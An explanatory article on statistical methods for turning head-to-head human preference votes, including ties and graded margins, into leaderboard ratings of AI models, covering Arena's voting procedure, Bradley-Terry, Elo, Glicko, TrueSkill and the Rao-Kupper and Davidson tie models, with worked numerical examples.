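# Turning Head-to-Head Human Preference Judgments, with Ties and Margins, into Ratings of AI Models

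## What people are asked and what a rating is

One common way to compare AI models is to show a person two answers to the same prompt, each from a different model, and ask which is better. Some evaluations also let the person call a tie or say how large the difference is. A statistical procedure then turns the judgments into one number per model, called its rating, and a leaderboard ranks the models by rating. Companies and researchers use this method to rate chatbots and systems that search the web, build websites, or generate pictures and video.

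In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone built a theory of measurement on comparing things in pairs, for qualities that can't be measured directly, such as attitudes and preferences. The Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind most AI leaderboards, dates from 1952. The main change since then is scale. Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, collects millions of votes through a website open to anyone. Voters can pick a winner or decline to, but they can't say how much better the winner was.

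### Why people judge answers in pairs

Many tests of AI models, such as multiple-choice exams, have an answer key, so a program can mark them. There is no answer key for a request to write a condolence letter or plan a week's meals. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Arena under its earlier name, adds two more criticisms of fixed exams. The questions are not much like what people type into a chatbot, and over time they can leak into models' training data, which makes a high score less meaningful.

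Chiang and colleagues asked voters only which of two responses was better, because they thought it too hard to hold many users to one grading rubric. If people score each answer out of ten, two voters who agree about every answer may still differ in their scores, with one giving sixes where the other gives eights, and a crowd of strangers can't be trained to score alike. A harsh marker and a generous one can still both pick the better of two responses. Pairing also holds the prompt fixed, so an answer to a hard question is compared only with another answer to the same question.

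A comparison, which arenas call a battle, consists of one prompt, two models' answers and one person's judgment between them. It doesn't show how good either answer is in absolute terms, because one answer can win whether both are terrible or both are excellent. A leaderboard can therefore place models only relative to each other, however many comparisons it gathers.

### One comparison, from prompt to reveal

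A comparison on Arena starts when a user types a prompt of their own. Arena then picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without naming the models. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), at least one model must be publicly available; the other may be an unreleased model that its developer is testing under a codename.

Arena's *How It Works* advises users to vote for whichever answer "best fits your needs" and offers no checklist for accuracy, tone or length. A voter who wants a quick answer and a voter who wants a thorough one therefore apply different standards, and their votes count the same. Users who can't decide after the first pair of answers can keep chatting with the same two models and vote later. In the data that Chiang and colleagues described in January 2024, conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, and answers averaged 269 tokens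 (the word fragments in which models process text), or roughly 200 words. Their interface had a button for each answer, plus "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for people who could not choose.

Arena shows the models' names after the vote. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), Arena's guide, explains that the next prompt goes to a new pair even if the user stays in the same chat. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings exclude votes cast once the names are visible and votes from a separate mode in which users choose the two models by name. This is meant to keep a voter's opinion of a company out of the vote. A model may still name itself in its answer, so Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI". A publicly available model joins the leaderboard once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and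 typically more.

Specialist arenas follow the same procedure but change who votes or what the models receive. SciArena, which takes questions about scientific literature, retrieves 30 passages from research papers and gives the same passages to both models. It also instructs the models to write plain text and has another language model standardize the formatting, so that bold type and bullet points are less likely to sway the voter (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). MedArena admits only clinicians. It checks the credentials of American users against a professional network or the national register of providers, and shows the voting buttons only when both models have finished writing (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Both platforms let voters add a written reason, which clinicians on MedArena did for 153 of 1,571 votes.

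### Answer formats and signed margins

A forced choice offers only "A" and "B". Some designs add a tie, and four-button designs also add "both are bad". On a graded scale, people choose a phrase that describes how much better one answer is. A five-point scale usually offers "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better", and a seven-point scale adds a plain "better" between "slightly" and "much" on each side. With a slider, people drag a marker to any point between the two answers instead of choosing a phrase.

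To compare these formats it helps to write every judgment as a signed margin, a number whose sign shows which answer won and whose size shows by how much. Zero is a tie. With positive numbers in favour of A, the usual translations are these:

| Format | Possible judgments | Signed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two choices | A; B | +1; −1 |
| Win, loss, tie | A; tie; B | +1; 0; −1 |
| Four buttons | A; tie; both are bad; B | +1; 0; 0; −1 |
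| Five-point scale | A much better, A slightly better, same, B slightly better, B much better | +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 |
| Seven-point scale | as above, with "better" between "slightly" and "much" | +3, +2, +1, 0, −1, −2, −3 |
| Slider | any position between the two ends | any value from +100 to −100 |

Swapping the two answers flips the sign and changes nothing else. A judgment that names a winner, whatever its margin, is a decisive vote.

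The translation loses information in nearly every row. In a forced choice, a person who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess is recorded as a preference. "Both are bad" becomes a zero, just like a tie between two excellent answers. By January 11, 2026, SciArena voters had preferred the answer labelled A 9,107 times and the one labelled B 9,392 times, declared 1,746 ties, and pressed "both bad" 587 times. As signed margins, the last two groups become 2,333 indistinguishable zeros, about 11 percent of the 20,832 votes.

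With graded scales, the analyst has to choose how much each grade is worth. Coding "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 2 makes the second gap exactly twice the first, which the people answering never claimed, and coding them as 1 and 3 would preserve the same order. Scales of different lengths also need a common unit to be compared. Dividing each margin by the largest possible on its scale makes "much better" worth 1 on both the five-point and the seven-point scale. One person's 60 on a slider may be another's 90, even though a slider looks more exact. Marks out of ten have the same problem, except that they rate each answer instead of the gap between two.

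In Arena's mathematics, Chiang and colleagues represent each person's judgment as a number between 0 and 1. They mostly use only 0 and 1, but note that the approach extends to ties and to "different degrees of preference". Doubling the number and subtracting 1 gives a signed margin between −1 and 1, where positive values favor the model listed second.

### Ratings, log-odds and rating points

Printing how often each model beats each other one, instead of ratings, would be impractical for a leaderboard because there are too many pairs. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text leaderboard, which makes 90,951 possible pairs. Its 9,241,799 votes average about 100 per pair, but they are spread unevenly because Arena retires old models and picks new and leading ones more often.

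A rating is a single number estimated for a model from all its comparisons. For 427 models, 427 ratings replace 90,951 win rates, one for each pair. This works only if the difference between two models' ratings is enough to predict how often one will beat the other, even if the two have rarely or never been compared.

The Bradley-Terry model uses log-odds to relate rating differences to win rates. Suppose model A wins 64 percent of its decisive votes against model B. The odds are 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.58. An even match has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and if A won only 36 percent, the log-odds would be −0.58. The model uses log-odds because of this symmetry and because, like rating differences, they can grow without limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

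Leaderboards seldom print log-odds. They multiply by about 173.7 and get rating points, a scale borrowed from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. (The multiplier is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10.) A lead of d points then converts into a chance of winning like this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead (d = 100) means about a 64 percent chance of winning. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and 400 points gives 91 percent. The formula allows only a win or a loss, so when ties are common, the meaning of these percentages depends on how a leaderboard counts ties.

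Predictions depend only on the differences between models' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point has to be set by convention. The top model on MedArena had a rating of 1,110 in November 2025, and the top model on Arena's text leaderboard had 1,527 a year later. These two ratings aren't comparable because the leaderboards have different pools of models and different voters.

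Within one leaderboard, the conversion shows how much a difference in rank matters. On November 22, 2026, Arena's leading text model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was 7 points ahead of the second, Gemini 4 Argon. By the formula, that lead gives it a 51 percent chance of winning, an advantage few users would notice. The fifteenth model, 34 points behind the leader, would beat it about 45 percent of the time. Granite 4.1 8B, a far cheaper model rated 1,305, should beat the leader in roughly 22 votes out of 100.

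### Who uses these ratings

Arena started as a UC Berkeley research project in 2023, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The project became Chatbot Arena, then the company LMArena, and is now called Arena. In January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The text leaderboard alone now has more than 9 million votes.

Published totals for the whole platform differ widely. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. Constantin, covering the same revenue milestone in June 2026, reported more than 10 million evaluations. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions of a vote. LMArena had already claimed 50 million votes in January 2026 across text, images, video, search and web development, and a platform-wide total may include votes that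 no leaderboard uses, such as those from users who could see the models' names. The vote count for a particular leaderboard is a better measure of how much evidence its ratings are based on.

LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) had 3,846,390 votes on 37 models in December 2025. By November 29, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 88 image models and counted 953,510 votes in the art category. Specialist arenas are much smaller, but their voters know the subject. SciArena has 20,832 votes on 47 models, and MedArena has 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians on 12 models.

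Developers use the results to choose between versions of a model before release and to advertise, and they pay Arena for detailed analyses. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) gives the model's leaderboard rank in its headline, then reports a gain of 79 points over the company's previous image model. A 79-point gain means that the new model would beat the old one about 61 percent of the time. Critics dispute how much the choice of opponents and voters can distort such figures.

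### A hundred votes

A small invented example makes it possible to follow each method by hand. Suppose that 100 people compare models A and B on a five-point scale and answer as follows:

| Judgment | Votes | Signed margin | Votes × margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 15 | +2 | +30 |
| A slightly better | 25 | +1 | +25 |
| Tie | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B slightly better | 20 | −1 | −20 |
| B much better | 10 | −2 | −20 |
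| Total | 100 | | +15 |

Without the margins, A has 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, so 70 of the votes are decisive. Ties are more frequent here than SciArena's 11 percent, which makes it easier to see how each method handles them.

A's net win rate is its wins minus its losses as a share of all votes, which is 40 percent minus 30 percent, or 10 percentage points. The mean signed margin also uses the strength of the votes. It is the sum of the last column, 15, divided by the 100 votes, which gives 0.15 on a scale from −2 to 2.

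Both summaries put A ahead, but on different scales. When the largest possible margin is rescaled to 1, the mean signed margin is 0.075, compared with a net win rate of 0.10. A's lead is a little smaller when strength counts because 45 of the 70 decisive votes were only "slightly better", which counts half as much as "much better". Assigning different numbers to the five labels would change the mean but leave the net win rate at 10 points.

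## Estimating ratings from wins and losses

Turning votes into ratings requires a formula that links ratings to win rates, usually the Bradley-Terry model, and a method for finding the ratings that best fit the votes. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. The Elo update, which comes from chess, approximates the same result one vote at a time. The examples below use only the 70 decisive votes out of the hundred, because ties can be counted in several ways.

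### The Bradley-Terry model

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, before Bradley and Terry formalized it. If u_A and u_B are the ratings of models A and B in units of log-odds, then

P(A beats B) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

In the first form, e^(u_A) is A's "strength", and A's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength, so a model of strength 4 has a 4/7 chance of beating a model of strength 3. The second form is the rating-points formula in different units.

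For any proposed ratings, the formula gives the probability of each vote. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole set of votes. In the running example, A won 40 decisive votes and lost 30, so if p is A's chance of winning, the likelihood is p^40 × (1 − p)^30. This is highest at p = 40/70, or 57.1 percent, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.288 and a lead of 50 rating points. The votes are about twice as probable under a 50-point lead as under equal ratings, and nearly 400 times as probable as under a 200-point lead.

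With two models, maximum likelihood only gives back the observed win rate. With hundreds, one set of ratings has to fit every pair at once, and software searches for the ratings that maximize the logarithm of the likelihood:

log-likelihood = sum over all votes of ln P(winner beats loser)

Taking the logarithm turns a product of millions of small numbers into a sum without changing which ratings fit best. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the votes are independent, so fifty votes from one person count as much as one vote from each of fifty people.

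This calculation is the same as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row in a table with one column per model. The row has +1 in the first model's column, −1 in the second's and 0 everywhere else, and the outcome is 1 if the first model won. The coefficient the regression finds for each column is that model's rating. Any statistics package can therefore produce a leaderboard, and analysts can add columns for other influences on the vote. Arena cites this ease of extension as one reason it chose Bradley-Terry.

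### Expected wins must equal observed wins

A's rating affects only the votes in which A took part. If p is A's predicted chance in one of those votes, raising u_A slightly increases the log-likelihood at a rate of 1 − p if A won, and lowers it at a rate of p if A lost. At the best ratings these effects cancel out. Adding them up over all of A's votes leaves the number of A's wins minus the sum of A's predicted chances, so

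A's observed wins = sum of A's predicted chances over all its votes

The right-hand side is the expected number of wins given the ratings. Statisticians call this the score equation, and it holds for every model at once.

The score equation shows how the fit adjusts for opponents. Suppose two models each win 60 percent of their votes, one against weak opponents and the other against strong ones. The second needs a higher rating for its expected wins to equal 60 percent. Given who met whom and how often, the ratings depend only on each model's total number of wins, not on which opponents it beat. Many tables of win probabilities would match the same totals. As Fang and colleagues note, the Bradley-Terry table is the one with the most entropy, meaning that it adds the least information beyond the totals.

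### Comparing models that never met

Suppose a third model, C, has met B but not A:

| Pair | Decisive votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 | A wins 40, B wins 30 |
| B against C | 70 | B wins 42, C wins 28 |
| A against C | 0 | none |

The odds are 4 to 3 for A against B, and 3 to 2 for B against C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rating differences add, so the odds multiply, and A's odds against C are 4/3 × 3/2 = 2. A should therefore beat C in two votes out of three. In rating points, A leads B by 50 and B leads C by 70, so A leads C by 120. Few pairs on a large leaderboard have many direct votes, so most depend on chains like this one.

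Now suppose 70 people compare A and C directly and split evenly, 35 to 35. No single set of ratings can match all three results, and the new fit is a compromise:

| Result | Observed wins | Expected wins under the new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40 | 36 |
| B over C | 42 | 38 |
| A over C | 35 | 39 |

A's total is still right, because 40 + 35 and 36 + 39 both equal 75. But its lead over B has shrunk from 50 points to about 10, even though the votes between A and B have not changed. Errors of four votes in 70 could easily be due to chance. Large errors that persist as votes accumulate would suggest preferences that a single rating per model cannot describe, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

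### When the votes cannot fix the ratings

Only differences between ratings matter, so an analyst has to anchor the ratings, either by setting one model's rating to a chosen value or by making all the ratings sum to zero.

A more serious problem arises if the models fall into two groups with no votes between them, such as English-language and Japanese-language models in separate arenas. Every rating in one group could then rise by 500 points without making any observed vote less probable. A single ranking requires a chain of comparisons from each model to every other.

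Even a connected set of votes may have no best ratings. Suppose a new model wins its first 12 votes, all against the same opponent. The chance of 12 straight wins is 32 percent with a 400-point lead, 89 percent with 800 points, and 99 percent with 1,200. A larger lead always fits the votes better, so the estimated lead grows without limit. The same happens to a group of models that has never lost to the rest. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite and unique ratings, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. However the models are divided into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten one in the other.

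The usual fix is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood that grows with the size of the ratings, so that an extreme rating is chosen only if it fits the votes well enough to outweigh the penalty. Arena's published formula includes an optional penalty of this kind. Bayesian statisticians get much the same result from a prior, an assumption about which ratings were plausible before any votes came in. One simple prior adds an imaginary win and an imaginary loss to the record. The new model's 12 wins and no losses become 13 and 1, which gives a lead of 446 points. Adding only half a win and half a loss would give 559 points, so the choice of prior matters a great deal with 12 votes. With 800 wins and 400 losses, adding one of each changes the rating by about 0.2 points.

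### Thurstone's curve

Thurstone's theory leads to a different formula. It assumes that each answer's impression on the judge varies randomly around the answer's true quality, and that the judge picks the answer that made the better impression. If the variation follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, then the cumulative normal curve converts a gap in quality into a win rate. The same assumptions give the Bradley-Terry formula if the variation instead follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a slightly different shape.

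For closely matched models, the choice of curve hardly matters. In the example where A beats B in 57.1 percent of votes and B beats C in 60 percent, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 66.7 percent of the time, and the normal curve predicts 66.8 percent. The predictions differ more for lopsided pairs. If A beats B and B beats C 90 percent of the time each, Bradley-Terry gives C a 1.2 percent chance against A, while the normal curve gives it 0.5 percent. A leaderboard that compares the newest models with one another mostly has gaps too narrow for people to notice the difference between the curves. The choice matters more for an arena that pairs leading models with very weak ones, or that links distant models through long chains of comparisons.

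### The Elo update

Arpad Elo developed a rating system for chess in which ratings change after every game. After a comparison between A and B,

A's new rating = A's old rating + K × (result − p)

where the result is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and p is the chance of winning that the old ratings gave A. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K sets the size of the changes, and a common value is 32. If both models start at 1,000 and A wins, A rises by 16 points to 1,016 and B falls to 984. Beating a far weaker model would have earned A almost nothing.

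The term in brackets, result − p, already appeared in the derivation of the score equation. It equals 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss, which is the rate at which the log-likelihood of that one vote changes as A's rating rises. An Elo update therefore moves the ratings slightly in the direction that makes the latest vote more probable. This is a stochastic gradient step, and *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) gives a short derivation. In units of log-odds, K = 32 is a step size of about 0.18.

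*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) lists three shortcuts that Elo takes compared with a full maximum likelihood fit. Elo takes one step instead of repeating until the ratings stop changing, uses only the latest result, and starts from the current ratings. That step is a gradient step on the likelihood when Elo uses the Bradley-Terry curve. Arpad Elo first proposed the update with the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that this version is not a gradient step for Thurstone's model, whose gradient has an extra factor that depends on the rating gap between the players. Nearly everyone now uses Elo with the Bradley-Terry curve.

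How much do the shortcuts cost? If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the ratings stay constant, not much: Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proves that Elo learns them at a rate competitive with the best known methods. But with a fixed K the ratings never settle, because each new vote moves them however many came before. They also depend on the order of the votes. Here is A's final lead over B after the same 70 decisive votes in two extreme orders, with both models starting level:

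| Method | A's 40 wins first, then its 30 losses | A's 30 losses first, then its 40 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, K = 4 | −10 points | +64 points |
| Elo, K = 32 | about −340 points | about +410 points |
| Maximum likelihood | +50 points | +50 points |

Real votes arrive well mixed, so the damage is usually much smaller, but the table still shows the trade-off in choosing K. A large K lets a new model climb quickly but gives the last few dozen votes most of the influence, while a small K steadies the ratings but keeps new models near their starting value for longer.

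### Why Arena stopped using Elo

Arena used Elo updates at first and soon ran into this trade-off. Chiang and colleagues explained in December 2023 that they found the ratings too variable and tried tuning K. They then ran Elo on 1,000 random orderings of the votes. This gave stable ratings, but the confidence intervals they computed from the same orderings were too wide, because they included variation caused only by vote order.

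That month Arena switched from Elo to a Bradley-Terry fit of all the votes at once. Elo suits chess because players improve and decline, and because their ratings can be updated without a central record of games. But Arena holds every vote in one place, and most of the models it tests don't change. The average ratings and the ranking barely changed after the switch, so the main gains were more stable ratings and better measurement of their uncertainty.

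The assumption that models don't change is weaker for models that companies run on their own servers, since a company can alter a model without notice. Arena had been combining the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When Chiang and colleagues separated them, the March 2023 version was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152. They could not tell whether the gap arose because users preferred the older version or because the voters and available opponents had changed.

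Elo's supporters can point to this kind of drift. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) examined many sets of game results and found that they departed significantly from the Bradley-Terry model, and that players' skills and the choice of opponents often changed over time. It proves that Elo can still predict well under those conditions. It also warns that Elo can put players in the wrong order when the choice of opponents is uneven, even if the players have a consistent order. This matters more for a leaderboard, which exists to publish an order, than for a system that only has to predict the next game. Arena still uses an online version of its score for some projects, including one that rates models, target phrases and human players together. Arena describes this version as adapting to changing data but never converging.

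### Glicko and TrueSkill

Elo adjusts a model's rating by the same amount whether the model has 20 votes or 20,000. Glicko, which Mark Glickman introduced in 1995, corrects this by storing a rating deviation for each player, which measures how uncertain the rating is. A player's rating changes more after each result when its deviation is high, and results against opponents with high deviations count for less. Suppose models A and B have the same rating, B's deviation is 50 points, and A wins. If A's deviation is also 50, A gains about 7 points. If it is 200, A gains about 86 points and its deviation falls to 174.

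Glicko processes results in batches called rating periods. The deviation can grow again between periods to allow for changes in skill since the last result, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes. A later version, Glicko-2, also tracks how erratic each player's results are.

Researchers at Microsoft designed TrueSkill to match players on Xbox Live. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) reports that the mean starts at 25 and the spread at 25/3 by default. After each result, approximate Bayesian inference shifts the mean and usually narrows the spread. TrueSkill can also handle teams and games with many players, which pairwise voting doesn't need.

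| Method | Stored for each model | Votes used in each update | Does order matter? | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, batch | Rating | All of them | No | Penalty or prior, if any |
| Elo | Rating | The latest | Yes | K |
| Glicko | Rating and deviation | One rating period | Between periods | Starting deviation, length of period |
| TrueSkill | Mean and spread | The latest | Yes | Starting values, allowance for drift |

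One argument for TrueSkill is that adding a model barely changes the existing ratings. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), which ranks AI models by having them debate each other, found that adding one model moved DeepSeek V3's Bradley-Terry score from 1,963 to 1,981, and it uses TrueSkill for this reason. But a shift in one score doesn't necessarily change any prediction, because the zero point is arbitrary and all the scores may have risen together. Where the gaps between older models do change, as in the three-model example above, the fit has used new evidence about them. TrueSkill's stability is convenient for publishing a league table, but it arises partly because TrueSkill leaves out that evidence.

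### Testing the methods on human votes

At the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues presented *Ranking Unraveled*, which compares Elo, Glicko, Bradley-Terry and a Markov chain method on two sets of human votes. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move from model to model, usually toward the winner of a comparison, and models are ranked by how often walkers visit them.

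The first set came from Chatbot Arena and had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, spread unevenly, with one model appearing in 954 and another in 30,416. The second came from SLAM, a controlled evaluation of 11 models on questions from a particular domain. It had 2,858 comparisons, and each model appeared in 501 to 529 of them.

Daynauth and colleagues first took every trio of models in which A beat B in most of their comparisons and B beat C in most of theirs, and counted how often each method ranked them A, B, C. They then fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and used it to predict the number of wins in the remaining quarter. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when predicted and actual wins match for every pair.

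| Method | Trios in order, Arena | Trios in order, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM votes, the methods predicted almost equally well, and a ranking by plain win rate correlated at 0.98 with the Bradley-Terry ranking. A rating model has little to correct when every model meets the same opponents equally often. On the uneven Arena votes, Bradley-Terry kept the most trios in order, but Elo made the best predictions.

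Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless advise against Elo, because its accuracy varied widely across the 100 values of K they tried. Even with 10,000 shuffles each, two runs ranked a pair of SLAM models in opposite orders. Averages over that many shuffles should agree to within about a point, but the ratings changed by more than ten, so the cause may be how the researchers combined the shuffles. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley-Terry for the rest. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), a summary from their university, also puts Glicko first for uneven data.

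The case for Glicko over Bradley-Terry is weaker than this advice suggests. Glicko led on neither measure for the Arena votes, and its main advantage was that its accuracy changed little with its settings. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's lower F1 score to its overrating of frequent winners such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This explanation is hard to accept because, by the score equation, a maximum likelihood fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins in the votes it uses. The treatment of ties is a more likely cause. Their formulas count a tie as half a win for Elo but include only wins in the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which spreads the Bradley-Terry ratings further apart. They are right that new models can rank too high after a few lucky votes, but a prior or a minimum number of votes also deals with this problem.

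### Arena-Rank

The current public implementation of Arena's method is LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a free Python package. A user supplies a table with three columns, for the two models' names and the winner, and a few lines of code return ratings with confidence intervals. In the package's sample output, from a public set of about 140,000 votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points and OpenAI's o3 has 1,079. The 45-point gap means Gemini should beat o3 about 56 percent of the time.

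According to LMArena, the package runs more than 30 times as fast as the code it replaced, partly because it calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of refitting the ratings to many random resamples of the votes. It can also give extra weight to models with few comparisons and accepts additional columns in the regression. Arena has continued to add columns, including two in May 2026 that, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, correct for biases in a new source of votes.

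Speed is no longer a reason to prefer Elo over Bradley-Terry. In *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica*, Ustalov (2024) timed a rival open-source package on 1.7 million Arena comparisons of 129 models. The Bradley-Terry fit took 1.17 seconds and the Elo calculation took 1.26.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the package and the public data. Because Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, outsiders can check the calculation and repeat it on the released sample, but they can't fully reproduce the published ratings.

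## Ties and what they mean

The ratings so far leave out the 30 ties among the hundred votes. On a real arena, leaving out ties would discard a lot of data. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters called a tie in 18.7 percent of them and pressed "both are bad" in another 17.0 percent, so more than a third of the votes had no winner.

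An analyst can drop tied votes, count each as half a win for both models, or extend the Bradley-Terry model so that it predicts ties as well as wins. Rao and Kupper published one of the two standard extensions in 1967, and Davidson published the other in 1970. According to Agresti (1992), both papers illustrated their methods with the same 1958 experiment on 30 secretaries.

In the formulas below, d is A's rating minus B's, in units of log-odds.

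### Dropping ties or splitting them

If ties are dropped, the Bradley-Terry formula describes only the comparisons that have a winner. A's lead is the 50 points calculated earlier, however many ties there were. Two models that tied in 95 percent of their comparisons and split the rest 4 to 3 would also be 50 points apart, although few users would notice a difference between them.

The half-win method gives each vote a result y, which is 1 if A won, ½ for a tie and 0 if B won. The best ratings maximize

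sum over all votes of: y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

where p comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A tie therefore adds half the term for a win and half the term for a loss. A's 40 wins and 30 ties become 55 points out of 100, and its lead is ln(55/45) = 0.201, or 35 rating points.

Arena's leaderboard counts a tie as half a win for each model. *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its own ratings in the same way, treats "both are bad" votes as half-wins too. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also counts ties as half-wins but leaves out "both bad" votes, so two analyses can start from the same Arena data and fit different sets of votes.

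When a win scores 1 and a tie scores one half, a 100-point rating gap means that the stronger model's expected average score is 0.64 per vote. *RSI Arena* describes this as a 64 percent chance of winning a vote, which is strictly true only if there are no ties. If 30 percent of votes are ties, the stronger model wins 49 percent of votes, slightly less than half, and loses 21 percent.

Counting a tie as half a win also pulls the two models' ratings together. Under Elo with K = 32, a model 200 points ahead has an expected result of 0.76, so it loses about 8 points when it ties. This makes sense if a tie is evidence that the two models are close in quality.

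### The Rao-Kupper model: a cut-point

Rao and Kupper assume that a voter feels some difference between the two answers, equal to the rating gap plus random variation. The voter names a winner only if the felt difference is larger than a cut-point, η, in either direction. Anything smaller is a tie:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − η)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + η))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

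When η is zero, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Glenn and David had published a similar model in 1960, using a normal distribution for the random variation, as Thurstone did.

In the example, A wins 40 percent of all votes, which is log-odds of −0.405, and B wins 30 percent, which is −0.847. Solving d − η = −0.405 and −d − η = −0.847 gives d = 0.221 and η = 0.626. A therefore leads by 38 rating points, and a voter names a winner only when they feel a difference of at least 109 points.

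The same idea extends to graded scales, which need more than one cut-point on each side.

### The Davidson model: a third option

Davidson treats a tie as a third option that competes with the two answers. Let s_A = e^(u_A) and s_B = e^(u_B) be the models' strengths, and let ν be a number that sets how common ties are:

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

P(tie) = ν√(s_A s_B) / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

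The formula for B has s_B on top, so dividing A's formula by B's leaves s_A / s_B, whatever the value of ν. The ratio of A's wins to B's therefore depends only on their strengths. This follows from Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds between two options stay the same when a third becomes available. Under this axiom, a tie button would take votes from A and B in proportion to the votes each had before.

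A's strength is 40/30 of B's, which gives a lead of 50 points, and ν is 30 / √(40 × 30), or 0.87.

This is the same lead as with ties dropped, but the two methods agree exactly only when there are two models. With hundreds of models sharing one ν, ties also affect the ratings in the Davidson fit. If a pair ties more often than ν predicts at its current rating gap, the fit moves the two ratings closer together.

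### Why the leads differ

The four methods imply different splits of the 30 people who called a tie if they had to choose a model. Half-wins would give each model 15 votes. Under Rao-Kupper, a person inside the cut-points still feels a slight difference, which favors A a little more often than B, so A would get 15.5 votes. Dropping ties and the Davidson model both imply that the 30 would split 4 to 3, like the decisive votes, so A would get 17.1.

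| Method | A's lead with 30 ties | A's share of those ties in a forced choice | A's lead if there were 100 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 50 points | 17.1 | 50 points |
| Half-wins | 35 points | 15 | 20 points |
| Rao-Kupper | 38 points | 15.5 | 31 points |
| Davidson | 50 points | 17.1 | 50 points |

In the last column, A still has 40 wins and B 30, but there are now 100 ties. If ties count as half-wins, A's lead would shrink toward zero as ties increased further, while under the Rao-Kupper model it would level off at about 25 points.

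A lead of 50 under one method is therefore not a stronger claim than a lead of 35 under another. The votes between A and B cannot settle which method is right, because Rao-Kupper and Davidson both reproduce the 40, 30 and 30 exactly. The two models make different predictions only across many pairs, where they disagree about how quickly ties become rarer as the gap grows. With η and ν fixed at the values above, they predict these shares of ties:

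| Lead | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| 100 points | 28.2% | 29.4% |
| 200 points | 22.7% | 27.0% |
| 400 points | 10.7% | 19.9% |

Neither the Rao-Kupper model nor the Davidson model fits Arena's votes clearly better. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both to 1,374,996 comparisons of 129 AI models. The average log-likelihood per vote was −1.0095 for Rao-Kupper and −1.0100 for Davidson.

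### Different tie thresholds for different pairs

In the data that Ameli and colleagues used, 20.4 percent of comparisons were ties. That is too low to include the "both are bad" votes that Chen and colleagues counted, so Ameli and colleagues probably left those out.

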